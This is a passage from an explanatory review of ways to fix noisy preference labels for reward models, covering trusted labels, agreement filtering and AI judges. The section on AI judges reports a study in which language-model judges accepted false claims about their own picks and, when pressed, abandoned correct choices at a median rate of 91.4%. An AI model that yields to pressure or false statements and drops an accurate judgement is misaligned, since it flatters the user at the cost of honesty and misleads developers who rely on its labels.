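ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in every row, including the last, where the labels came from an untrained scoring layer that agreed with people only at chance level. The reward model should have learned little or nothing about people's preferences from those labels, yet its accuracy was 5 points higher than with training on trusted labels alone. Some other effect of the training procedure probably caused that gain, and may have contributed to the gains in the other rows.

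Trusted labels are the most promising repair for shortcut cues, because careful judges can show how much weight length or formatting deserves. Developers can also use these labels to measure tiredness among labelers if the trusted set covers every subject and stage of collection. But if the specialists who supply trusted labels cannot find an error, they will confirm the mistaken label. On a contested pair, the developer's choice of whom to trust determines whose preference the reward model learns.

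A trusted set drawn from the original pairs also has the same gaps, so the developer would still have to collect any missing comparisons.

### Training only on pairs that people agree on

If a dataset has several labels per pair, the developer can keep only the pairs on which labellers largely agree. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), using a crowd of people who compared the behaviour of simulated bodies learning to stand, walk and run. Training only on examples with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the policies.

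This result is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of how useful a label is. People probably agree most when one body walks and the other falls over, but such comparisons teach a reward model little about the difference between a good walk and a slightly better one. Metcalf and colleagues also found that human and simulated labels could produce similar policies even when the labels did not agree strongly.

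Filtering by agreement only partly carries over to chatbots. People watching a body learn to walk mostly want the same thing, so the filter should not remove many minority preferences. In chatbot data, it could remove nearly everything that a minority wants. Chatbot answers can also contain errors that the whole crowd misses, and the filter would keep the labels that miss them.

However, Lin and colleagues trained better language model policies when they dropped the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps. Together, the studies suggest that developers should test an agreement filter by evaluating the policy trained on the filtered data, rather than assume the filter helps.

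### AI judges in place of annotators

An AI judge doesn't get tired and costs far less than a person, so a developer might use one to relabel the whole dataset. Wu tested how firmly fifteen language models stuck to their choices. Each model compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained its choices, and Wu then replied in one of several ways.

In one condition, Wu calmly told each model that it had picked the other answer. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Much of the ability to detect the false statement depended on the model's own explanation still being in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly worse at detecting it.

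In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The models then gave up their choice at a median rate of 91.4%. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement for the other two.

The 91.4% is not an error rate for AI labels, because a judge in a labelling pipeline normally gives one verdict and nobody argues with it. Most of the fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The experiment still shows that a developer should not let a judge see anyone's opinion of the answers, and that asking a judge whether it is sure can change a correct label.

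Software bugs, as well as poor judgement, can corrupt AI labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. A bug or bias in an automatic judge can affect every label, not just the ones a single careless annotator would have produced.

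Biases that AI judges share with people are harder to find because they make the judges look more accurate. As the length-bonus example showed, a model that shares the annotators' bias can match more of their labels than a model with the true rewards. A developer who picks the judge that agrees most often with people could therefore pick the biased one.

Formatting is probably one bias that people and GPT-4 share, since both tend to prefer answers with lists and bold text. Newer results from Frankel and colleagues show that small reward models still differ from people mainly on length and formatting. That test measures where models differ from human labels, so it would not detect a preference for length that models and people share.

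Using several judges removes some of their individual quirks. On all four datasets in Yeh and Li's comparison, removing pairs by a majority vote of six reward models gave better scores than removing pairs whose labels GPT-4o disagreed with. GPT-4o had to pick one answer even when both were harmful, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The six models tended to split on them, which made removal more likely.

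Adding more judges doesn't correct a bias they all share, and it can't supply a comparison missing from the dataset. An AI judge may know facts that an ordinary annotator doesn't, which would let it catch some errors the annotator missed. To check whether it does, a developer needs cases where someone has established the right answer independently of both the judge and the original annotators.
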